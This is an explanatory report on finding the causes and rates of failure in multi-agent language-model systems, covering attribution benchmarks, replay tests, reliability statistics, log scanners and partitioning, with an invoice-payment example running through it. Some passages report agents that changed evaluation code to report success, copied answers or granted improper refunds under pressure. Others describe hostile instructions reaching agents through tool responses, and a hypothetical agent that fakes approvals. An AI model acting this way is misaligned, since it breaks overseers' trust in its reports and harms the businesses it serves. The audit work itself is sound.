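Applied literally, the formal test of inevitability would seldom identify either model as the cause. Language models sample their output at random, so there is nearly always some chance that a later model detects the mistake. Failure is strictly inevitable only once the payment tool has sent the money. In practice, the result depends on a judgement about which component was supposed to check for mistakes.

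### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. The questions came from existing tests of general assistants and often required web research. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their labels, and they settled those cases by discussion.

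Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same agents and steps. They gave a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On Magentic-One, no method found the right step in more than 8.8% of runs.

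The two scores differ partly because an agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can have the wrong step but the right agent. In the invoice run, each component acts only once, so an auditor who finds the component has also found the step.

### The measured value of fuller traces

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such logs. In the invoice case, an auditor with only the outputs would see a memo recommending a payment of £48,000. The auditor could not tell whether the assessment model missed the mismatch between the purchase order and the total, or never received the purchase order because the scaffold failed to attach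 it.

Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark released in April 2026. They recorded 380 runs, of which 220 failed. The failures include 91 runs of Magentic-One, 85 of Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 44 of SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Each trace contains the full input and output of every step, the tool logs, and metadata such as the system's configuration and code. The benchmark also includes an environment for rerunning each case.

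Three people with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems labelled the failures. They worked independently, then discussed every uncertain case until all three agreed, and then checked some of each other's labels. Chen and colleagues measured agreement before the discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, 0.8 is reliable and anything below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Chen and colleagues say that they divided the traces among the annotators, but not how many traces had more than one independent label, so it is unclear how many traces these figures cover. Since the experts often disagreed about the step before discussion, a method that identifies a different step from the label may still have found a real cause.

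The best method that worked from the stored trace alone was an agent based on GPT-4o that could open the input and output of any step. Chen and colleagues varied how much of the trace it could see and, in a further test, let it rerun parts of the case:

| Material available | Correct answer known? | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Yes | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | Yes | 56% | 19% |
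| Outputs and inputs | Yes | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | Yes | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replay | Yes | 67% | 33% |
| Full trace | No | 59% | 26% |
| Full trace and replay | No | 61% | 28% |

In the first five rows, the method has access to the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, to which tests passed. An auditor of the £48,000 payment has similar information, because the supplier's invoice shows the right amount. The last two rows apply to a monitor that reads runs whose correct result nobody knows.

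Fuller traces help find the step that caused a failure, and inputs help more than metadata. But even with the full trace and the correct answer, the method named the wrong step in about seven runs out of ten. It did worst on early mistakes. In Magentic-One, most failures began in the first third of a run, where the method found only 8% of the responsible steps, compared with 52% in the last third. This may be because a bad plan can look reasonable until it makes a later step fail.

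Replay added only three percentage points, or about six more correctly identified steps in 220 runs. The method proposed up to three suspect steps, reran the case up to each one, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked for improvement over the next three steps. Because it stopped there, it did not test whether the correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues chose this short window because longer runs add random variation, and because many failures came from design flaws that no single correction would fix.

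### Results from August to October 2026

Newer methods do better on Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the error backwards from the final answer along the hand-offs, and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which of up to four suspect steps, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs an open-weight model over the trace and trains a small network to recognise responsible steps from that model's internal activations, so it doesn't require access to the internals of the agents that failed. *BLADE* (2026) audits how the agents used information.

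| Method | Test data | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | 74% | 33% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | – | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 67% | 50% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | – | 45% |
| Jin and colleagues | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | – | 36% |
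| Jin and colleagues | TraceElephant, Magentic-One | – | 27% |
| *BLADE* | Average of five sets of natural and injected failures | 67% | 58% |
| Jin and colleagues | AFTraj-2K | – | 84% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro | – | 91% |

These figures are not enough to rank the methods. On Magentic-One, the two methods differ by less than one run out of 58. On the algorithm-generated systems, the choice of language model could explain the five-point gap, since Liao and colleagues' result fell from 50% to about 40% when they replaced GPT-4o with any of three open-weight models. They also list an older method, CHIEF, at 45.6% on these systems, but Jin and colleagues measured 39.8% when they ran it with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Jin and colleagues' TraceElephant results cover only 175 of its 220 runs and leave out SWE-Agent.

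The highest scores come from easier conditions. Jin and colleagues tested their network on AFTraj-2K and Who&When Pro after training it on other runs from the same two benchmarks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) also reports that the labels in Who&When Pro come from errors its makers injected on purpose. Giving a model the whole log found the right step 52% of the time on *BLADE*'s test data, but only 5% and 16% of the time on the two parts of Who&When in Liao and colleagues' comparison. For naturally occurring failures, then, the best of these methods find the labelled step in roughly a quarter to a half of runs.

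Other choices make comparison even harder. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, and it also counts predictions within one or three steps of the label as correct. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing irrelevant steps before a model judged the trace improved all six methods it tested. The best combination found 50.0% of the steps that caused failures.

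A method can even score well without reading the trace. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time on their test data. They propose reporting a method's positional lift,

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

where a positional rule always names the first, middle or last step. Several published systems keep a clear advantage after this correction, but on failures where the agent simply gave up, the methods they tested gained nothing.

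Choosing the last step worked so well because of how the benchmark labelled such failures. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the required result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent had stopped or handed the task to a person while success was still possible. No step had made failure inevitable, so the label was placed by convention at the point where the agent gave up. If the invoice system had left the supplier unpaid because the assessment model never finished its memo, an auditor could say where work stopped but not which action had ruled out payment.

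### How replay tests a causal claim

The methods that only read a trace predict what a correction would have done, and they can wrongly identify something that often accompanies failure as its cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a safety benchmark in which hostile instructions reach an agent through responses from online services or through local files. Responses from services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the hostile instructions in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, and an adjusted comparison found no clear difference between the routes. Likewise, if 85% of all a company's payments passed through the extraction model, finding that 85% of the wrong payments did too would be no evidence against the model.

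Replay tests the claim by carrying out the correction. In the invoice case, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the files, databases, model versions and settings to their state just before the extraction model returned the structured file, and connect a dummy payment tool.
2. Put a file with the correct total of £4,800 in place of the original output, and let the rest of the system continue.
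3. Restore the same state again, put the original file back, and let the system continue from there.
4. Repeat both versions several times and compare how often the system pays the right amount.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this comparison to score diagnoses of failed runs. If aₜ is the agent's original action at step t and a′ is the proposed correction, the score is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

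where Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is the number of continuations of each kind. The second term is a placebo. It measures how often the agent succeeds after a restart with no correction at all.

In one experiment, 13 models received the traces of 62 failed runs from a simulated online retailer. For each run, each model had to choose one step and propose a replacement action. The original agent then continued from the correction five times. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. No difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that single corrections often work than that any particular model is best at finding them. All the failed runs came from small models in one simulated business, and two-thirds came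 from the same model.

### Random sampling and changed environments

Without a placebo, an auditor can easily credit a correction with a success that would have happened anyway. When Canale and Soulis ran a placebo, restarting the runs at a random step and repeating the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. At that rate, five reruns with no correction would produce at least one success about 80% of the time. The placebo has to start from the same step as the correction because the rate depends on the step. At the steps that Grok 4.7 chose, only about 4.5% of placebo continuations succeeded.

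In one of their cases, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete e-mail about compensation. The models proposed different corrections:

| Correction | Successes after the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Send a proper e-mail at step 43 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order that the agent had skipped, at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

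The changed refund probably made matters worse, but the auditor could not have known this from its zero successes alone. Five continuations are still few for judging a single case. If the lookup at step 34 made no difference, three successes among the ten continuations would all fall in the corrected group by chance about one time in twelve.

The restored environment also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 states, restored five identical copies of each, and compared the copies with the original run as it continued. The copies always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence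 of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. When the researchers restored that position too, all 24 cases matched.

An auditor should therefore replay the case unchanged and compare it step by step with the original trace. Comparing replays only with each other is not enough, and neither is comparing final outcomes, which in this experiment were the same even where the steps differed. When a model runs on a provider's servers, the auditor may be unable to reproduce its random choices exactly. The auditor can instead repeat the unchanged replay many times and check that its overall results are close enough to those of the original system.

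A mistake may also have altered the environment before the auditor intervenes. Suppose the system had copied the £48,000 into the company's ledger as well as the structured file. If the auditor corrects only the file, the assessment model may read £4,800 in the file and £48,000 in the ledger, a conflict that could not have arisen if the extraction had been right. To measure the full effect of the wrong extraction, the auditor has to restart the system from a point before the ledger entry or correct both records.

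### Several sufficient causes

When several mistakes contribute to a failure, replay may confirm more than one responsible step or none. If the extraction model adds a zero and the assessment model ignores the purchase order, correcting either step prevents the wrong payment. Replay then confirms both as causes, and the auditor needs one of the two definitions to decide which to call responsible.

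Now suppose that the extraction model copies the total wrongly and a separate lookup returns the wrong bank account. Correcting only the total sends £4,800 to the wrong account, and correcting only the account sends the supplier £48,000. An auditor who tests one step at a time will therefore find no decisive mistake. To fix the payment, the auditor has to correct both mistakes together. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, there were 5 failures out of 62 that no model's correction fixed, and they suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

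*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides credit between interacting steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A step's Shapley value is the improvement from correcting it, averaged over every order in which the steps could be corrected. With the missed check, whichever correction comes first makes the run succeed and the other adds nothing, so each step gets ½. With the wrong total and wrong account, the run succeeds only after the second correction, so each step again gets ½. The values are the same even though fixing either fault would be enough in the first case and the company would have to fix both in the second. An auditor who reports Shapley values should therefore also report which combinations of corrections worked. The method has so far been validated only on synthetic cases.

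### Locating a fault and explaining it

A successful correction shows a step where someone could have rescued the run, but the problem may have started earlier. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or issue the right refund would repair the run, but only the skipped document explains why the refund was wrong. Agreement among models about which step went wrong also poorly predicts whether their corrections will work. GPT-6 Astra named the step that most other models chose in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth when Canale and Soulis scored the corrections by replay.

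A model that is good at finding faults after a run may be worse at preventing them during one. Canale and Soulis had four of the models supervise the same runs live, with one chance to replace an action and no information about whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed the runs afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised them live. As a supervisor, it often stepped in early and made the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

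Replay can confirm that the extraction model's output caused the wrong payment without showing why the model wrote £48,000. The model may have missed a decimal point, followed a malicious instruction on the invoice or confused two columns. Replaying the step with parts of the invoice changed can show which feature of the invoice matters, but not how the model computed the wrong total from it.

For many repairs, the company only needs to know which component failed. It can replace the extraction model, have a second model extract the total independently, or require a person to confirm every total before the assessment model receives it. It can also rerun a failed case from the faulty step. Airbus made a repair of this kind after Qantas Flight 72. It changed the software that received false data from a faulty unit, although investigators never found what had triggered the fault. When the company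 replaces a component, it assumes that the component does the job its name suggests. That may not be true if the company trained its models together and they learned to do parts of each other's jobs.

Other repairs require knowing why the extraction model failed. Rewriting its instructions will help only if the new wording addresses the cause of the error, and retraining requires examples of the kind of invoice that triggers the error. The company also needs to know the trigger to pick out the past payments most likely to be wrong. If the trigger is a decimal point, the company can search for invoices that print totals in that format. Without knowing the trigger, it has to recheck every total the model extracted.

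## Estimating failure rates from many runs

Explaining the £48,000 payment doesn't show how often the company's system pays a wrong amount. To estimate that, an auditor needs traces from many runs and a way to tell which payments were wrong. If people compare 3,000 payments with the original invoices and find 12 mistakes, the observed failure rate is 0.4%. The auditor can also compare the rate between suppliers, or before and after a change of model. A count of failures by component is less reliable, because automated methods often attribute failures to the wrong step.

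An archive without failures is harder to interpret. The observed failure rate is zero, but a system that gets one invoice in 5,000 wrong on average would still process 3,000 without a mistake more than half the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run fails with probability p, whatever happens in the other runs. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies

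(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a company has processed 3,000 invoices without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the archive can't show that. A company that pays 50,000 invoices a year would make about 50 wrong payments at a 0.1% failure rate. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

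### What the rule assumes

The rule holds only if the runs are independent, the components stay the same, future cases resemble past ones, and someone recognises every failure. A system built on language models can break any of these conditions.

Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so they may not be independent tests. Suppose the 3,000 invoices came from 30 suppliers, and the extraction model's mistakes depend only on the layout. A hundred invoices in the same layout provide no more evidence than one. The auditor has only 30 independent tests of how the system handles a new supplier, so the bound on the failure rate for a new supplier's invoice is about 10%.

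The count starts again when a component changes. If the company rewrote the extraction model's instructions after 2,900 invoices, only the last 100 count, and the bound is 3%. A provider may also update a model without the company noticing. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a repair to ordinary software can likewise introduce a fault worse than the old one, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. With replay access, the company can run the new version on the stored invoices instead of waiting for new ones. This is a fair test only if the developers didn't use those invoices to write the new instructions.

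A failure rate also applies only to the setting in which it was measured. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. If only 150 of the 3,000 invoices were in a foreign currency, the bound for foreign invoices is 2%, which matters if the company expands abroad. Fraudsters cause a more serious problem, because they can look for the kinds of invoices the system gets wrong and send more of them.

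Finally, a failure that nobody notices counts as a success. Suppose the company learns of wrong payments only when suppliers complain. Underpaid suppliers will probably complain, but many overpaid ones won't. If people notice a fraction d of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn). If d is 20%, 3,000 invoices without a complaint show only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%.

### Testing for very low failure rates

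Safety engineers reached the limits of this method long before language models existed. For a system that runs continuously, they count hours instead of runs. If failures occur at a constant average rate, t hours without one give an upper bound of 3/t failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. To support that rate through failure-free operation alone, engineers would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. The requirement is still reasonable, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

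Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

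Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system and compared its total running time with the estimated mean time to the next failure. The ratio was 22 at the 40th failure and had risen to 70 by the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

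Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. The invoice system partly fits. To bound its error rate at one in a million, the company would need three million successful runs. If each took ten seconds, 100 copies running in parallel would finish in about three and a half days. Finding three million independent, realistic invoices with known totals would be much harder.

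*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way. Certification of safety-critical software therefore relies heavily on evidence about the development process.

### Why component failure rates do not simply multiply

A company might hope to achieve a very low failure rate by combining components with moderate ones. Suppose the invoice system uses two extraction models and pays only if their totals match. Each model is wrong on 1% of invoices. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of invoices, or one in 10,000. In general, the rate is

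P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong) + c

where c is the covariance, which measures how far the two models' errors tend to occur together. It is zero if the errors are independent.

Some invoices are harder to read than others, and this alone can make c positive. Suppose a tenth of all invoices are poor scans. Each model misreads a tenth of the poor scans and makes no other mistakes, so it is still wrong on 1% of all invoices. If the models' errors on poor scans are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the poor scans, or 0.1% of all invoices. This is ten times the 0.01% predicted by multiplying their overall error rates.

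Butler and Finelli show how much an estimated failure rate can depend on assuming that failures are independent. They consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on the result, where each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. To narrow the range, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, and confirming a very low rate of joint failure takes as long as confirming any other rate that low.

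*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

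Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Yet on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed. If programs failed independently at that average rate, eight would almost never fail on the same input in a million cases. The formal test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary cases. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Most of the students had only a few months of work experience, so the exact rates may not apply to professional programmers. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments also found dependent failures. Using several versions may still be safer than using one, but engineers can't calculate how much safer from the versions' individual failure rates.

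### When language models make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions of programs again, because language models have made code so much cheaper to write. Using models from different developers might seem to make the versions independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how different such models are in practice. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

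| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these connections. When 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, their departures from human ratings were also correlated. A company that replaces two weak models with two strong ones may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to both models.

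These percentages show how often two models agree when both get a question wrong, not how often both get it wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the agreement, because two models that gave the same correct answer would then both count as wrong. The 60% doesn't carry over to the invoice system, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while an invoice total can be wrong in many ways. But a check that compares two totals would still fail if both models made the same error. If both extraction models miss the same faint decimal point, the totals match and the payment goes through.

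Shared mistakes also affect audits that use a language model to count failures. Kim and colleagues tested judges that marked other models' answers by comparing them with the judges' own answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted mistakes that they also made. This overestimation was often greater for models from the judge's own developer. The judges underestimated the accuracy of models that were more accurate than they were.

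### Failures that scores miss

A failure rate can also be wrong because automatic scoring misclassifies runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports many such errors in the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow the airline's policy. The usual score, pass^5, is the share of tasks that an agent would complete successfully five times out of five.

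Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents almost never completed and tasks where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether runs marked as failures should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

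Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents had therefore averaged less than 2% on the flawed tasks, and an evaluator who trusted the original score would have greatly underestimated them. The judging models considered only failed runs, so this search was better at finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

The score also didn't show how the agents failed. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline would probably consider this worse than a failure to complete a booking, though each counts as one failed task.

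Kirgis and colleagues also collected examples from other evaluations. Some agents got good scores by copying answers they found online or by changing the evaluation code to report success. Others refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A scoring bug in one benchmark led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. These examples show what can go wrong with a score, but not how often it does.

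### Building and checking an automated log reader

People can't read every trace in a large archive, so auditors use scanners, which are programs that search traces for a particular behaviour. Dubois and colleagues recommend seven steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Organise the logs in a database and deal with incomplete runs.
3. Read a sample by hand, including runs of different lengths and with different scores.
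4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner that detects those signs.
6. Compare the scanner's verdicts with human labels.
7. Use the results to flag individual runs or to analyse patterns across many.

Dubois and colleagues had a language model read whole transcripts from their cybersecurity tests because a keyword search had missed some refusals. The model sorted the transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. A model used this way sometimes reports something that isn't in the transcript, so they advise making it cite the relevant passage.

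To check a scanner, people label a sample of traces, ideally without seeing the scanner's results. The sample should include traces that the scanner did not flag, because otherwise nobody will find the cases it missed. The auditor can then calculate the scanner's precision, which is the share of flagged traces that contain the behaviour, and its recall, which is the share of real cases that it flagged. The auditor has to repeat the check whenever the model behind the scanner changes.

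On 400 samples, Dubois and colleagues' scanner detected refusals with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998. It chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives these results for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model they describe. After reviewing the results, the researchers broadened the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the same samples. Kirgis and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on samples not used to refine the scanner, because it may do better on cases its developers have already seen than on new ones.

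Refusals are relatively easy to recognise. Kirgis and colleagues' two judging models had the harder job of deciding whether a benchmark task was flawed, and they raised many more false alarms:

| Model | Tasks flagged | Flawed tasks among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. Both models flagged at least six of the same sound tasks, so counting only the tasks that both flagged would still have included errors. The human labels are also open to dispute. A team at Amazon checked the same 50 tasks by hand and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41.

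### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Half of the tasks in that benchmark were flawed, but misconduct in a company's archive is probably much rarer. Suppose an auditor is looking for runs in which an agent faked a manager's approval. A scanner flags 90% of the runs with a faked approval and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Its precision depends on how common faked approvals are. For an archive of 10,000 traces, the expected results are:

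| Share of runs with a faked approval | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The scanner is equally good in all three rows. In the last one, there are so many honest runs that even 1% of them far outnumber the real cases. If r is the share of runs with a faked approval, s the share of those that the scanner flags and f the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, then

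precision = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

The number of flags is therefore a poor estimate of how common misconduct is. In the last row, the scanner flags about 1.1% of all runs, eleven times the true rate. An auditor who knows the scanner's error rates can correct for this. If q is the share of runs flagged, the corrected estimate is

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

When misconduct is rare, this estimate is very sensitive to f. If f is 1% but the auditor thinks it is 0.9%, the estimate will be about 0.2%, twice the true rate. Measuring f precisely takes many labelled traces. By the rule of three, 400 honest traces without a false alarm would show only that f is below about 0.75%, which allows up to about 75 false alarms in 10,000 traces.

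Finding cases is easier than estimating how many there are. People can read the 109 flagged traces in the last row and discard the false alarms in about a hundredth of the time needed to read the whole archive. For rare and serious incidents, Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise designing the search to miss as few cases as possible.

The auditor still doesn't know how many cases the scanner missed (one, in this example), and can learn about the 9,891 unflagged traces only by reading some of them. If people read 300 at random and find no faked approvals, the upper bound on the rate among all unflagged traces is 1%, so the scanner could still have missed nearly 100 cases. To lower that bound to ten cases, people would have to read more than 2,500 unflagged traces and again find none.

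## What modular safety-critical software guarantees, and on what grounds

Makers of aircraft and cars also build systems from many components, and they need failure rates far lower than anyone can confirm by counting successful runs. They therefore rely on other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, barriers between components and records of each component's development. Each guarantee they offer applies to the invoice system only if that system meets the guarantee's premises.

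### Keeping a fault inside its partition

In older aircraft, each function, such as the autopilot or flight management, has its own computer and exchanges only limited data with the others. A fault therefore tends to stay where it began. Newer designs run several functions on one shared computer to save weight, power and maintenance, so a faulty function could overwrite another's memory or take all the processor's time. Partitioning separates components so that a fault in one cannot corrupt another's memory or data, or take its processor time.

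Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, proposed a "gold standard" for partitioning, which requires a shared computer to contain faults as effectively as an ideal system where every function has its own processor and every connection has its own line. Because software can't be tested on this hypothetical system, he also gave a second version, which requires that the behaviour and performance of software in one partition not depend on the software in the others. This is noninterference with timing included. It lets a developer test a function while the other partitions are empty and expect the same behaviour when they are full. Rushby adds that the second version needs a qualification, because most functions are supposed to send each other data.

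Engineers protect memory and time separately. For memory, part of the processor checks every access against a table of the locations the current partition may use. The kernel, a small core of the operating system, maintains that table. For time, the kernel must ensure that no partition can change how often, how promptly or for how long another can use the processor.

Without partitioning, engineers have to develop every program that shares a computer to the standard of the most critical one, because a fault in a minor program could disable a critical one such as the autopilot. Rushby recommends partitions even between equally critical programs, because showing that a program has no unintended effects is much harder than showing that it does its job.

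ARINC 653 is the avionics industry's standard interface for partitioned operating systems. It gives each partition fixed memory and fixed time slots in a repeating schedule. But Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, quotes a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, has a similar requirement called freedom from interference. A failure in one element must not spread to another and break a safety requirement. Engineers have to consider interference through timing, memory and the exchange of information. When elements exchange information, a message might arrive corrupted, late, twice or out of order. Checksums and sequence numbers can reveal these faults, but not that the sender calculated the wrong value. In the invoice system, a checksum would confirm that the assessment model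 received the £48,000 that the extraction model wrote.

### The seL4 proofs

Most evidence for partitioning comes from analysis and testing, but the small kernel seL4 also has mathematical proofs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave only as its specification allows. Later proofs established that a program can change only the data its permissions cover, and that information flows between partitions only where the permissions allow it. For some processors, researchers extended the result from the C code to the compiled kernel, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

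The proofs assume that the hardware works as documented and that some unverified low-level code, such as the kernel's boot code, is correct. They also assume that devices that can write directly to memory are under control and that the permissions are set correctly. The information-flow proof doesn't cover timing, so one partition might still get information about another by timing its own memory accesses.

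Klein and colleagues estimate that the 2009 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. Many companies run their AI components in containers on Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and no comparable proof. These companies rely on testing and experience as evidence that the components are isolated.

### Isolation in the invoice system

This evidence does not depend on what a partition contains, so it applies equally to a neural network. The company could run the extraction model, the assessment model and the payment tool as separate processes, and give only the payment tool access to the bank. A crash in the extraction model could not damage the payment tool's memory, and the model could not write to the ledger directly. With limits on processing time, a large number of invoices from one supplier could not delay all the others.

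If both models run on the same provider's servers, an outage there stops both. The company also has to trust the provider to keep its customers' data separate.

Partitions do not separate instructions from data inside one model either. Rushby notes that tasks within a single partition have no protection from each other, and pieces of text in a language model's prompt are similarly unprotected. The company's instructions and the supplier's invoice enter the same computation, and no kernel prevents the invoice from affecting how the model follows the instructions. A designer who needs that boundary has to put it between two models, as CaMeL does with its privileged and quarantined models.

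Partitioning also blocks only unintended routes. The £48,000 reached the assessment model in the structured file, a route the designers intended. The components need contracts to rule out wrong data on an intended route.

### Combining contracts

A contract states what a component guarantees provided that its inputs meet stated assumptions. Engineers combine contracts with the assume-guarantee rule:

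- Component 1 always delivers A.
- Component 2 delivers G whenever it receives A.
- Therefore, the two together always deliver G.

In the invoice system, A could be "the total in the file equals the total on the invoice", and G could be "the memo recommends payment only if the invoice total matches the purchase order". The rule is valid for any components, including black boxes, as long as nothing else interferes with them. Partitioning prevents such interference.

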